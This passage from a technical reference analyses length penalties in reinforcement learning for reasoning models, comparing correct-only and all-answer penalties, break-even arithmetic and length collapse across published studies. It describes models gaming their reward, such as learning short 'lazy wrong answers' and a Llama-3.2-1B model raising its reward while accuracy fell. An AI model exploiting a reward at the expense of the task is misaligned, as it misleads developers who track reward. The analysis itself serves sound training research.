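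After training for brevity, Qwen3-8B used half as many tokens on MATH-500, and its accuracy went from 93.6% to 93.8%. On the harder AIME 2025, it used 31% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell from 68.5% to 62.4%. Wrong responses also became shorter, although the reward penalized length only in correct ones. The tendency to write less had evidently spread from solved problems to unsolved ones, which is one way such a penalty could reduce accuracy on hard problems.

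Rakotonirina and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with other methods. One was reinforcement learning with a 16,000-token cap, which they treat as equivalent to no length penalty. It serves as a control for two methods that limit length more strongly, one with a cap that tightens from 8,000 tokens to 4,000 and the other with a penalty scaled to the shortest and longest rollouts in each group.

The table shows changes in average tokens and in accuracy, in percentage points. The baseline is a model trained similarly but without a length penalty, unless the table names the original model.

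| Model and study | Pressure for brevity | MATH-500: tokens, accuracy | AIME: tokens, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, Arora and Zanette | Correct-only, α = 0.2 | −32%, −2.4 | 2024: −20%, −1.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, Arora and Zanette | Correct-only, α = 0.4 | −51%, −12.3 | 2024: −32%, −3.4 |
| R1-Distill-7B, Arora and Zanette | Correct-only, α = 0.2 | −41%, −4.4 | 2024: −21%, −0.4 |
| R1-Distill-7B, Arora and Zanette | Correct-only, α = 0.4 | −49%, −9.4 | 2024: −16%, −2.4 |
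| Qwen3-4B-Base, Nohara and colleagues | ALP, best strength | – | 2024: about −45%, +5.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base, Nohara and colleagues | Shortest versions against longest | – | 2025: –, −8.2 for each |
| Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues | ALP (accuracy averaged over three test runs) | −14%, −1.5 | 2025: −3%, −0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, Rakotonirina and colleagues | Cap of 8,000, then 4,000 | −38%, −0.6 | 2025: −31%, −11.5 |
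| Qwen3-8B, Rakotonirina and colleagues | Penalty scaled to the group | −60%, −1.8 | 2025: −52%, −16.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, Rakotonirina and colleagues | Both stages of their method, against the original model | −50%, +0.2 | 2025: −31%, −6.1 |

As expected, Qwen3-8B can drop half its tokens on MATH-500 with almost no loss of accuracy, but not on AIME. The R1 distillations seem to show the reverse, though they shortened their AIME answers much less than their MATH-500 answers. Only Qwen3-4B-Base clearly combined a large reduction in tokens with higher accuracy on AIME, and its unpenalised version was unusually inaccurate for the length of its answers.

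Rakotonirina and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the shortest correct solution out of eight, and here too a smaller cut in length came with a smaller loss of accuracy. The model's AIME 2025 responses shrank by only 8%, and it lost 2.4 points. Arora and Zanette's 7B model lost 35.7 points on AIME 2024 when its responses shrank by 57%.

### Testing claims of no loss

Papers on shorter reasoning often report little or no loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues cut output length by more than 70% with a plain cut-off and report higher accuracy than all previous baselines. They attribute earlier losses to poor reinforcement learning rather than to the form of the penalty. Better training may well reduce the loss, but beating earlier methods doesn't show that brevity causes no loss, since the better training could have added more accuracy than the cut-off removed.

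Average accuracy can hide a larger loss on hard problems. The 1.2-point average loss on Qwen3-8B combines a 6.1-point fall on AIME 2025 with a 3.0-point rise on GPQA Diamond and small rises on MATH-500 and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The average is a fair summary for someone whose questions resemble that mixture, but it understates the loss on hard mathematics by a factor of about five.

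Accuracy scores from small tests are noisy. With one attempt at each of 30 problems and a true accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 18 points. More attempts per problem reduce the error from random variation in a model's answers, but not the error from which 30 problems the exam happened to contain. Comparing two models on the same problems removes part of that second error. Rakotonirina and colleagues made 64 attempts per problem, so the 6.1-point loss they found is unlikely to come from random variation in the answers.

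Noisy scores also make it easy to find a flattering result among several. Arora and Zanette's summary for the 7B model reports savings of 30% on MATH with a 1% loss in accuracy, about 50% on GSM8K with similar accuracy, and 16% on AIME with slightly higher accuracy. The MATH and GSM8K results match α = 0.1, but at that setting the AIME score was 4.4 points below the original model's. Only α = 0.05 gave a higher AIME score than the original model.

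CARE, a method proposed by He and colleagues, splits each group of rollouts into a shorter and a longer half, then adds a reward for being shorter or longer, depending on which half was more accurate. Their summary similarly pairs accuracy gains of up to 4 points with 37% less reasoning, but the two figures come from different models and baselines. The 4-point gain is for Qwen3-1.7B on HMMT 2026, another competition, compared with training for correctness alone. It averaged about 2 points when they repeated the tests three times. The 37% reduction is for Qwen3-4B compared with the original model, and it falls to 11% when compared with correctness-only training.

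The choice of starting model can also hide a loss. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to the R1 distillations themselves, so almost any such training could improve them. Training without the penalty (α = 0) raised the 1.5B model's GSM8K score from 76.3% to 85.8%. Training with α = 0.2 raised it only to 79.5%, so the penalty lowered accuracy by 6.3 points even though the model improved on its starting score. The 7B distillation in Rakotonirina and colleagues' study also seemed to lose nothing, with its average rising from 50.3% to 50.7%, but they give no unpenalised run for that model.

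Some of the shortening also happens without a length penalty. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning within a 4,096-token limit shortened answers and generally maintained or improved accuracy on MATH-500 before any penalty was added. In He and colleagues' experiments, training that rewarded only correct answers cut Qwen3-4B's average length by 30%, probably in part because of the 6,144-token training limit. Comparisons between published models are even weaker evidence. *Just Enough Thinking* relied on other groups' released models, which differed in training data, settings and number of steps, because the team lacked the computing resources to retrain them all.

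Limits on output length during testing can distort results the most, because they penalise the original model for its long answers. Before brevity training, Arora and Zanette's 7B model scored 41.0% on AIME 2024 with a limit of 8,000 tokens, 50.0% with 16,000 and 55.7% with 32,000. That 14.7-point range is about six times the largest AIME loss caused by the length penalty used in training the same model.

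He and colleagues tested CARE with a 16,384-token limit. The original Qwen3-8B averaged 13,177 tokens on AIME 2025, so the limit probably cut off many of its attempts. It scored 45.7%, and CARE raised this to 53.9%. Rakotonirina and colleagues gave the same original model 40,000 tokens on the same exam, and it scored 68.5%. The two teams sampled with different settings, so the limit may not explain the whole gap. Still, the 8-point gain could be a loss if both models had room to finish. A developer who plans to run the model with a 16,000-token limit can rely on the gain. For other users, the result doesn't show whether the model trained for brevity can still solve the hardest problems that the original could.

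## At what point does the reward favour a quick guess over a full attempt?

A length penalty favours a quick guess when the extra tokens of a full attempt reduce the reward more than the extra accuracy increases it. With an all-answer penalty, this happens readily on hard problems, where a full attempt often fails and is still penalised for its length. With a correct-only penalty, it happens only where guessing is almost as accurate as a full attempt, and the penalty coefficient determines how close the two accuracies must be. In some training runs, outputs have shrunk to a few tokens and accuracy has collapsed, a more extreme result than this comparison predicts.

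### The break-even point

Suppose a model can handle a problem in two ways. A full attempt takes L₁ tokens and succeeds with probability p₁. A guess takes only L₀ tokens and succeeds with probability p₀. Under the all-answer penalty, R = c − λL, the full attempt earns p₁ − λL₁ on average and the guess earns p₀ − λL₀. The guess therefore earns more when

λ(L₁ − L₀) > p₁ − p₀

The left side is the extra charge for length and the right side is the accuracy that the extra length buys.

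Under the correct-only penalty, R = c(1 − α·f(L)), the averages are p₁(1 − α·f(L₁)) and p₀(1 − α·f(L₀)), so the guess earns more when

p₀ ÷ p₁ > (1 − α·f(L₁)) ÷ (1 − α·f(L₀))

Because f lies between 0 and 1, the right side can't fall below 1 − α, so the reward can favour the guess only if p₀ ÷ p₁ exceeds 1 − α. With α at 0.4, for example, the guess has to be right more than 60% as often as the full attempt.

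The table applies both rules to three problems. A full attempt takes 8,000 tokens and a guess takes 2,000. We set λ to 0.05 per thousand tokens, α to 0.4, and f(L) to L ÷ 10,000. With these values, the guess must be right at least 74% as often as the full attempt to earn the higher reward under the correct-only penalty.

| Problem | Chance of success: guess, full attempt | All-answer reward: guess, full attempt | Correct-only reward: guess, full attempt |
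|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95, 0.97 | **0.85**, 0.57 | **0.87**, 0.66 |
| Medium | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.20, **0.30** | 0.28, **0.48** |
| Hard | 0.02, 0.25 | **−0.08**, −0.15 | 0.02, **0.17** |

Both penalties favour the guess on the easy problem, which is what the developer wants, since 6,000 more tokens would add only two points of accuracy. Both favour the full attempt on the medium problem. On the hard problem, only the all-answer penalty favours the guess, because it deducts 0.30 more from the full attempt for its length, while the attempt gains only 0.23 in accuracy. A model that follows this incentive will produce lazy wrong answers, which are short, incorrect answers to problems it could have solved with more work.

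Under the all-answer penalty, the choice depends on the difference in accuracy between a full attempt and a guess, while under the correct-only penalty it depends on the ratio. A full attempt can't improve accuracy by more than p₁. If a full attempt is penalised by 0.30 more than a guess, the all-answer penalty therefore favours guessing on every problem that the model solves less than 30% of the time, even if the guess never succeeds. Under the correct-only penalty, a guess that never succeeds gets no reward, so it can't score higher than a full attempt.

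With a smaller λ, the reward would favour a full attempt on the hard problem. The guess and the full attempt earn the same when λ equals (p₁ − p₀) ÷ (L₁ − L₀), which is 0.003 per thousand tokens for the easy problem, 0.067 for the medium one and 0.038 for the hard one. At λ = 0.02, the reward would favour guessing only on the easy problem. But no single λ works for every mixture of problems. If the model can't guess a problem at all but solves it 10% of the time with 30,000 extra tokens, the break-even λ is also 0.003, so a penalty strong enough to shorten the model's answer to the easy problem would make it give up on this one. Some developers therefore vary the penalty with difficulty.

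Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, cut short the reasoning of the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation on MATH-500 and made it answer immediately. The model kept more than 90% of its originally correct answers with the first three quarters of its reasoning, about 75% with the first half, and nearly 50% with the first quarter. If an 8,000-token attempt followed the same pattern, the correct-only penalty in the table would narrowly favour cutting the last quarter, but not the last half.

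These ratios are only a rough guide to p₀ ÷ p₁. They average over many easy problems, and a guess on a hard problem is probably less accurate. But the model was not trained to answer early, and Zavidnyi and colleagues found with Qwen3.5-4B that training under a tight limit can make short answers much more accurate than those produced by a forced stop.

### When is more thinking worth its cost?

Researchers were studying how an agent should account for the cost of its own reasoning long before language models. In 1952, the mathematician I. J. Good distinguished rationality that ignores this cost from rationality that includes it. According to *Reflection and action under scarce resources*, a paper from the late 1980s, he later applied this kind of analysis to programs that search for moves in games. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built a theory around the value of computation, which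 is the expected improvement in the outcome from a further step of thinking, minus the cost of that step. An agent should keep thinking while this value is positive and then act.

The all-answer threshold applies the same rule to a choice between two lengths, with λ as the penalty per token. A model that guesses on the hard problem is therefore responding correctly to that penalty. At λ = 0.05 per thousand tokens, the penalty for 20,000 tokens cancels the reward for one correct answer. An attempt that uses 6,000 tokens to raise the chance of a correct answer by 0.23 incurs a penalty of 0.30, so it lowers the expected reward. If the developer would accept 6,000 tokens for that gain in accuracy, λ is too high.

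Penalising length only in correct answers doesn't follow Russell and Wefald's rule, because a failed attempt uses as much computation as a successful one but isn't penalised for it. The developer accepts this inaccuracy so that the reward does less to encourage the model to give up early.

Calculating the value of every possible line of thought is usually impractical, so many systems consider only one further step. This works when each step helps less than the one before, but these systems can stop too early when a long stretch of work yields nothing until the end. Training on sampled rollouts has a related limitation, because it can compare only the lengths the model produces. Suppose that on the hard problem the chance of success stays at 0.02 up to 6,000 tokens and then climbs to 0.25 at 8,000. At λ = 0.05, the average reward is −0.08 at 2,000 tokens, −0.28 at 6,000 and −0.15 at 8,000.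 A model whose attempts all take between 6,000 and 8,000 tokens would learn to write longer ones, although a guess at 2,000 tokens would earn more.

A model may therefore take a while to learn that guessing earns more reward. When Han and colleagues sampled 500 answers to one mathematics problem from the 7B distillation, answers under 1,000 tokens were extremely rare. But training on easier problems shortens outputs, and once this extends to hard problems, the model starts to produce the short attempts that the penalty favours.

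### A small model that gained reward by getting worse

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) report measured results in *Selective Latent Thinking* that can be used to check the arithmetic. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, which had already learned to write out solutions to grade-school problems, using GRPO with an all-answer penalty of 0.005 per token. That coefficient is a hundred times the one in the worked examples, but the model's solutions were also about a hundred times shorter.

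After 50 training steps, the model's average output on GSM8K had fallen from 78.4 tokens to 29.4 and its accuracy from 53.9% to 35.6%. Using 49 fewer tokens raised the reward by 0.245 and the loss of accuracy lowered it by 0.183, so the reward rose by 0.062 even though the model had become much worse at the task. With the same changes in length and accuracy, any coefficient above about 0.0037 per token would have increased the reward.

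Xie and colleagues also tested the model on three similar problem sets: GSM-Hard, which uses large numbers, and the easier SVAMP and MultiArith. The rewards in the table come from applying the training formula to these test results, not from training itself.

| Test | Accuracy at steps 0, 30, 50 | Tokens at steps 0, 30, 50 | Reward at steps 0, 30, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.9%, 41.6%, 35.6% | 78.4, 48.2, 29.4 | 0.15, 0.18, 0.21 |
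| GSM-Hard | 15.3%, 12.2%, 8.1% | 97.3, 59.7, 39.5 | −0.33, −0.18, −0.12 |
| SVAMP | 64.3%, 60.7%, 54.3% | 40.1, 25.7, 16.6 | 0.44, 0.48, 0.46 |
| MultiArith | 97.8%, 92.2%, 83.9% | 41.3, 27.7, 17.7 | 0.77, 0.78, 0.75 |

The reward rose most on GSM-Hard, where the model had the least accuracy to lose and the most tokens to save. On SVAMP and MultiArith, it rose until step 30 and then fell as outputs kept getting shorter. One explanation is that shorter outputs still earned a higher reward on harder problems, so the model learned to shorten its outputs on easier ones too.

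The coefficient was also extremely high. The penalty for 200 tokens cancelled the reward for a correct answer, though those tokens would have cost only 1.2 cents even at the early price of o1. Xie and colleagues used this run as a baseline for their method, which shortens reasoning by replacing parts of the text with internal vectors, and they report no other coefficient for the baseline. The result shows that a badly set length penalty on all answers can reward a model for getting worse, but it is weak evidence about mild penalties.

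### When every attempt in a group fails

The threshold concerns the average reward, but GRPO trains on advantages within a group. If every rollout in a group is wrong, an all-answer penalty gives each one a reward of −λL. The only difference between them is length. The group's mean and standard deviation are then both proportional to λ, so the coefficient cancels:

advantage = −(L − mean length) ÷ standard deviation of length

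Take four wrong rollouts of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens. Their advantages are +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60, and they stay the same if the developer makes λ a hundred times smaller. The model learns to fail faster at full strength. (GRPO programs usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation breaks down if λ is small enough.)

In groups that mix right and wrong answers, by contrast, the reward gap between right and wrong dominates the standard deviation, so the pressure on length shrinks with λ. In the four-rollout example at the start of this reference, the advantages of the two wrong answers differed by 0.66 under the all-answer penalty. With a coefficient a hundred times smaller, they would differ by only 0.007.

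How often this matters depends on the pass rate. If a model solves a problem with probability p, all G rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. For groups of 16, Lee and colleagues calculate that this happens 2.8% of the time at a pass rate of 20%. By the same formula, it happens 44% of the time at 5% and 72% of the time at 2%. This can create a feedback loop in which shorter attempts lower the pass rate, more groups end up without a correct answer, and those groups push the model towards still shorter attempts.

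The problem with such groups is that advantages don't shrink as the rollouts approach the same length. A difference of one token between two failures produces the same push as a difference of 5,000. Lee and colleagues call the effect explosive and argue that advantages grow without limit as the lengths converge. But in their own example of two wrong rollouts, the advantages are exactly +1 and −1 however close the lengths are, and in a group of 16 no advantage can exceed about 3.9.

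They also argue that a fixed penalty for exceeding a length limit avoids the problem, because it doesn't change with each extra token. This holds only when every rollout is on the same side of the limit. If some wrong rollouts are over the limit and others are under it, the size of the penalty cancels in the same way and the pressure remains.

With a correct-only penalty, every rollout in an all-wrong group earns zero, so the group has no effect on training. But in a group where every rollout is right, α cancels just as λ did. Such groups are common on easy problems. At a pass rate of 97%, all 16 rollouts succeed 61% of the time. Halving α to protect accuracy may therefore barely change the pressure to be brief on easy problems.

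Both effects come from dividing by the standard deviation. Arora and Zanette skipped that step, so their coefficients kept their intended effect. Another remedy is to discard groups whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, as Xie and colleagues did in a separate experiment with their own method.

### Length collapse

Length collapse is a training failure in which outputs shrink rapidly and accuracy falls with them. In *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) use the term only when the reward keeps rising as the outputs shrink. If the reward falls too, they call it training collapse. They saw length collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward that varies with length along a cosine curve, and training collapse when they trained the same model with the adaptive penalty ALP.

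Their most extreme result came from Llama-3.1-8B. When trained for correctness alone, it averaged 15.9% over five tests and used 697 tokens per answer. With the cosine reward, it averaged 9.5% and used nine tokens, barely enough to state an answer. Its MATH-500 score fell from 28.8% to 10.0%, and it scored 25.8% on GPQA Diamond, about as well as blind guessing.

Before the penalty, the model got most problems wrong even after a full attempt, so it had little accuracy to lose by guessing. The pattern is clearer in a version that Wang and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning without first teaching it from worked solutions. It scored 9.4% with 2,763 tokens per answer when rewarded only for correctness, and 9.2% with 61 tokens under the cosine reward.

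Wang and colleagues also give an example from Qwen2.5-7B. When asked to solve x² ÷ (x − 3)² ≥ 0, the model trained for correctness wrote out the critical points and the sign of each part, while the model trained with the cosine reward gave only the final answer, every real number except 3. Wang and colleagues interpret this as memorising answers instead of reasoning. But the answer was right, and the problem is easy enough to solve without written steps, so the example is better evidence that the model left out its working than that it lost the ability to reason.

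The penalty for drifting from the original model can't explain these collapses, because Wang and colleagues trained without it. Fatemi and colleagues suspected that this penalty shrinks outputs under GRPO.

In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, training seemed to work for a long time before it collapsed. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps with several different rewards, in groups of 16 and with at most 8,192 reasoning tokens. With an all-answer penalty equivalent to λ = 0.037 per thousand tokens, the model's MATH-500 answers at step 400 were 41% shorter than the original's, and its accuracy was only two points lower. By step 1,200, the average answer had shrunk from 5,553 tokens to 561 and accuracy had fallen from 88.8% to 68.0%. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell from 30% to zero.

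The break-even rule explains only part of this. The collapse raised the reward on AIME, where the saved tokens added 0.42 and the lost accuracy subtracted 0.30, but lowered it on MATH-500, where the figures were 0.18 and 0.21. These are again test figures, and the balance may have differed on the training problems. But the loss on MATH-500 suggests that something besides the average reward was shortening the outputs, such as the effect of all-wrong groups or a tendency carried over from harder problems.

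### Does sparing wrong answers prevent collapse?

Lee and colleagues conclude that penalising the length of wrong answers is the main cause of collapse. They argue that mixed groups apply a small, steady pressure against long failures and that all-wrong groups add occasional strong pushes. They report that all eight of the runs with a continuous length term on wrong answers collapsed. Only one of six collapsed among runs that confined the length term to correct answers or used a fixed fine. (These counts add up to 14, though the paper describes 11 reward configurations.)

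In their most controlled comparison, they kept the same bonus for short correct answers and varied only β, the weight of the length term on wrong answers. The table gives accuracy and average tokens on MATH-500, where the untrained model scored 88.8% using an average of 5,553 tokens.

| Weight on wrong answers (β) | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct-only), one run | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
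| 0 (correct-only), another run | 87.8%, 2,778 | 67.8%, 970 | 59.6%, 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 65.8%, 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 62.8%, 832 | 61.8%, 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 | 82.8%, 1,812 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

All three runs that applied the length term to wrong answers collapsed, and so did one of the two that applied it only to correct answers. Even if applying the term to wrong answers made no difference, there would be a 40% chance that the one run that didn't collapse was a correct-only run.

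A bigger problem is that the printed formula gives a wrong answer of length ℓ a reward of −β(1 − ℓ ÷ 8,192), which rises towards zero as the answer gets longer. If Lee and colleagues trained with this formula, the reward favoured longer wrong answers and the runs still collapsed, which is the opposite of what their explanation predicts. If the formula is a misprint, the runs may still support their explanation. Runs with two published rewards in their comparison, GRPO-LEAD and ReCut, also collapsed. As printed, GRPO-LEAD gives every wrong answer the same reward, and ReCut favours longer wrong answers. Among the collapsed runs, only the one with the all-answer penalty, c − λL, clearly penalised wrong answers more for being longer.

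All the collapsed runs rewarded shorter correct answers. The table also shows that accuracy depended much more on output length than on how the reward treated wrong answers. Accuracy stayed close to 88% until outputs averaged about 2,500 tokens, then fell steeply once they averaged less than 2,000. Shortening correct answers too much could therefore have caused every collapse in the comparison. Lee and colleagues blame it for the failed correct-only run and call it a second route to collapse.

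Even in the correct-only run that did not collapse, accuracy on hard problems fell sharply, from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 competition problems, and from 30% to 10% on AIME 2025. Lee and colleagues count the run as stable because they judge collapse on MATH-500.

Two other comparisons favour correct-only penalties more clearly, though neither settles why they work better. Han and colleagues trained the 1.5B R1 distillation with a bonus for brevity, first only on correct answers and then on all answers. Averaged over five mathematics tests, the results were:

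| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.9% | 4,765 |
| Brevity bonus for correct answers only | 63.3% | 2,710 |
| Brevity bonus for all answers | 60.2% | 4,658 |
| No brevity bonus | 62.4% | 3,974 |

Giving the bonus to all answers barely shortened the outputs, though it didn't cause a collapse. Han and colleagues explain that the model received conflicting signals, because a short wrong answer could earn about as much as a long correct one. By their formula, it could earn more. If the bonus for all answers is calculated like the one for correct answers, the shortest wrong answer in a group earns 1.29 and the longest correct one earns 1.05. When only correct answers get the bonus, that wrong answer earns 0.1.

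This conflict should reduce both accuracy and output length. Accuracy was lower, but outputs were longer than with no bonus. Some of the difference may be due to chance or unstable training. When Han and colleagues changed the relative weights of correctness and brevity in the correct-only version, average length ranged from 2,710 to 4,547 tokens, and raising the weight on brevity by 50% made outputs longer. The correct-only bonus clearly did best in this comparison, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

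Wang and colleagues use a separate model to grade how concise a solution is, and their reward counts the grade only if the answer is correct. When they counted it for wrong answers too, the correctness score on their validation problems dropped by 9.8%. Since the grade covers repetition and irrelevant steps as well as length, the result supports putting correctness first in general more than it supports any claim about token penalties.

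The arithmetic of the reward supports exempting wrong answers from the length penalty more strongly than the experiments do. Penalising the length of every answer creates an incentive to fail quickly on hard problems, and penalising only correct answers removes it. The experiments are more limited evidence because every study here used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, mostly on mathematics.

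### Warning signs

The reward can rise even during length collapse, because shorter outputs increase it. In the Llama-3.2-1B case, the reward on GSM8K rose by 0.06 while accuracy fell by 18 points. A developer therefore has to track accuracy separately, preferably on problems grouped by difficulty.

Very fast shortening is another sign. Between steps 200 and 400, outputs shrank by 42% in the correct-only run that later collapsed, compared with 9% in the run that survived. At step 400, the run that would collapse looked better, with almost the same accuracy and 1,900 fewer tokens per answer. By step 600 its accuracy had fallen seven points, and by step 800 another 13. Testing every 200 steps, as Lee and colleagues did, leaves little time to react.

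They also found an earlier sign of collapse in the rewards. In stable runs, fewer than 35% of groups gave every rollout the same reward. In runs that collapsed, the share passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy began to fall. With a correct-only penalty, identical rewards may mean that every rollout in the group was wrong, but with an all-answer penalty, the outputs must also be the same length.

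Before training starts, a developer can partly predict when the reward will favour guessing. They can stop the model's reasoning at several lengths, record how often it answers correctly at each one, and put the results into the break-even formula separately for easy and hard problems. This will tend to underestimate how much the reward will favour guessing, because training can make the model better at short answers.

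### Guesses that are often right

A correct-only penalty removes the incentive to guess when the guess has almost no chance of being right, but it can still favour a guess that is often right. Suppose a full attempt succeeds 90% of the time and a guess 70% of the time, with the same lengths and α as in the worked examples. The guess earns 0.644 on average and the full attempt earns 0.612, so the reward favours the guess even though it is 20 percentage points less accurate. An all-answer penalty of 0.03 per thousand tokens would favour the full attempt here, by 0.66 to 0.64. Correct-only penalties are therefore safer than all-answer penalties on problems that the model rarely solves, but not on all problems.

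The reward is more likely to favour guessing when a question has few possible answers. In the worked example, the correct-only penalty would favour a blind guess on a four-option question if the model's full attempts were correct less than 34% of the time. For a yes-or-no question, the threshold would be 68%.

One of Wang and colleagues' models also shortened its answers most on multiple-choice questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward from Kimi k1.5, a model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which gives a bonus to short correct answers and penalises the longer wrong ones. Compared with training for correctness alone, the average answer on GPQA Diamond fell from 628 tokens to 88, and accuracy went from 29.8% to 32.3%. Since neither score is far above chance, the longer reasoning had added almost nothing to accuracy on that test. On MATH-500, where the model had to produce the answer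 itself, the same reward cut average output from 536 tokens to 302 and accuracy from 78.2% to 66.4%.

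## Which answers should be penalised, and by what formula?

On hard problems, accuracy has held up best when the length penalty applies only to correct answers and measures their length against what the problem needs. A single length limit for all problems usually reduces accuracy more, because hard problems take the most tokens. But the same formula has given very different results in different training set-ups, so researchers disagree about how much the formula matters.

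### A common framework

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, write most length penalties in one form:

R = C + G × S

C is the reward for correctness, and S is the reward for length. G is a switch that determines when S counts, for example only when the answer is correct. The formulas differ mainly in whether they compare an answer's length with a fixed limit, the other answers in the group, or a budget that the user states in the prompt, as in *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025). LASER gives a bonus to correct answers that finish within a target length.

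The table applies these formulas to the same four rollouts as before: A (correct, 2,000 tokens), B (correct, 6,000), C (wrong, 1,000) and D (wrong, 8,000). N is the limit, budget or target, set here to 4,000 tokens. z is the number of standard deviations by which an answer's length exceeds the average length of correct answers in its group, and s(z) rises from 0 to 1 as z grows. The coefficient α is 0.4 for the group-relative penalty, 0.0003 for both versions of L1 and 0.5 for LASER. The last column gives B's advantage under GRPO, because a length penalty puts long correct answers most at risk.

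| Penalty | Formula | Reward: A, B, C, D | B's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | c | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1.00 |
| Cut-off | c if L ≤ N, otherwise 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.58 |
| Group-relative (Arora and Zanette) | c(1 − α·s(z)) | 0.89, 0.71, 0, 0 | +0.76 |
| Budget, exact (L1-Exact) | c − α × (distance of L from N) | 0.40, 0.40, −0.90, −1.20 | +0.99 |
| Budget, maximum (L1-Max) | c × (α(N − L) + 0.5), kept between 0 and 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.58 |
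| Bonus within a target (LASER) | c(1 + α) if L ≤ N, otherwise c | 1.5, 1, 0, 0 | +0.58 |

Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5B R1 distillation with most of these penalties on the same 40,000 competition problems, so the penalties can be compared fairly directly on an easier test and a harder one. LASER-D is a version of LASER that adjusts the target to the problem.

| Training | MATH-500: accuracy, tokens | AIME 2024: accuracy, tokens |
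|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 83.9%, 5,042 | 28.9%, 15,956 |
| Cut-off at 8,192 | 81.8%, 1,795 | 24.8%, 4,465 |
| Cut-off at 4,096 | 77.7%, 1,054 | 19.2%, 2,481 |
| Group-relative, α = 0.2 | 78.1%, 1,135 | 28.1%, 5,628 |
| L1-Max, 4,096 | 79.7%, 875 | 20.0%, 1,718 |
| LASER, target 4,096 | 83.9%, 1,914 | 31.0%, 5,915 |
| LASER-D, minimum target 4,096 | 84.2%, 1,872 | 34.2%, 5,750 |

The comparison doesn't include a run trained only for correctness, so any gain over the starting model may come from the extra training rather than the penalty.

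### Cut-offs

With a cut-off, a correct answer that runs over the limit gets the same reward as a wrong one. In the example, B, C and D all have an advantage of −0.58, so training makes B's successful line of reasoning less likely.

A length cut-off affects hard problems most. More than 75% of the starting model's answers on AIME exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH-500. Training with a cut-off at that length lowered accuracy by 4.1 points on AIME and 2.1 on MATH-500. A cut-off at 4,096 tokens lowered it by 9.7 and 6.2 points. The advantage of a cut-off is that training takes less compute, because the program can stop each rollout at the limit.

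### Penalties relative to the group

Arora and Zanette's penalty, by contrast, barely changed AIME accuracy but lowered MATH-500 accuracy by almost six points. Liu and colleagues also found that, early in training, the total reward rose while accuracy on the training problems fell. They conclude that the model was exploiting the length term by writing answers that were too short.

The length term can't easily explain a rise in total reward. If every answer in a group becomes shorter, the average length falls too, so the mean of s(z) over the correct answers stays close to 0.5. The extra reward may have come from the scores for failure, which were −0.5 for a wrong answer and −1 for a response in an invalid format. A model that replaces unfinished responses with short wrong answers gets a higher reward without solving more problems. The formula still rewards each answer for being shorter than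 the others in its group, however short they all become.

Weakening the penalty did not solve the problem. When the team reduced α from 0.4 to 0.05, MATH-500 answers grew only from 1,069 tokens to 1,193, and accuracy fell from 74.6% to 74.4%. Accuracy was slightly higher at the values in between, but never above 78.1%. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found the same problem with α at just 0.01. Their model scored 76.0% on MATH-500, compared with 87.2% after the same training without a penalty.

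They attribute this to how the formula measures length. Because z is a number of standard deviations, two correct answers of 100 and 102 tokens earn 0.89 and 0.71, just as A and B do. On easy problems, a model's answers become nearly equal in length, so a difference of one or two tokens starts to affect the reward greatly. In one of their examples, a model asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90° about the origin wrote a single line of working and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

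GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes this worse. Arora and Zanette left that step out of their original method, so both later studies may overstate the harm the method does.

Kimi k1.5's reward is also relative to the group. It places each answer on a scale from the shortest rollout to the longest, and penalises wrong answers in the longer half of that scale. With the length term at full weight, the four rollouts earn 1.36, 0.79, 0 and −0.50. When Li and colleagues tried this reward, training collapsed, which they attribute to the penalty on long wrong answers.

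### Budgets in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck trained a model to follow a length instruction, so that the user can choose how long it reasons. They started from DeepScaleR-1.5B and added "Think for N tokens" to each training problem, with N drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. They trained the model for 700 steps with L1-Exact, which penalises answers for being longer or shorter than N, and then trained a copy of it for another 120 steps with L1-Max, which treats N as a soft maximum.

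L1-Exact gives A and B the same reward because both miss the budget by 2,000 tokens. It also penalises wrong answers for missing the budget. At α = 0.0003, missing it by 3,333 tokens cancels the reward for a correct answer. If the prompt asks for 100 tokens and the problem takes 3,500, a wrong answer of 100 tokens therefore gets a higher reward than a correct answer of 3,500. This matters less than it would with an ordinary length penalty, since the prompt asked for a short answer.

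At budgets of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the length. Going from 1,024 tokens to 2,048 therefore gained about as many points as going from 512 to 1,024, but took twice as many extra tokens. The model missed its budget by an average of about 3% on mathematics, and by 20% to 40% on other subjects.

At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 was 20 to 25 points more accurate than S1, which controls length by cutting the reasoning short or adding "Wait". Training under a budget thus taught the model to reason better with few tokens. L1-Max matched the same model trained with a 4,000-token cap and no budgets, while L1-Exact scored about one point lower, mostly because of AIME.

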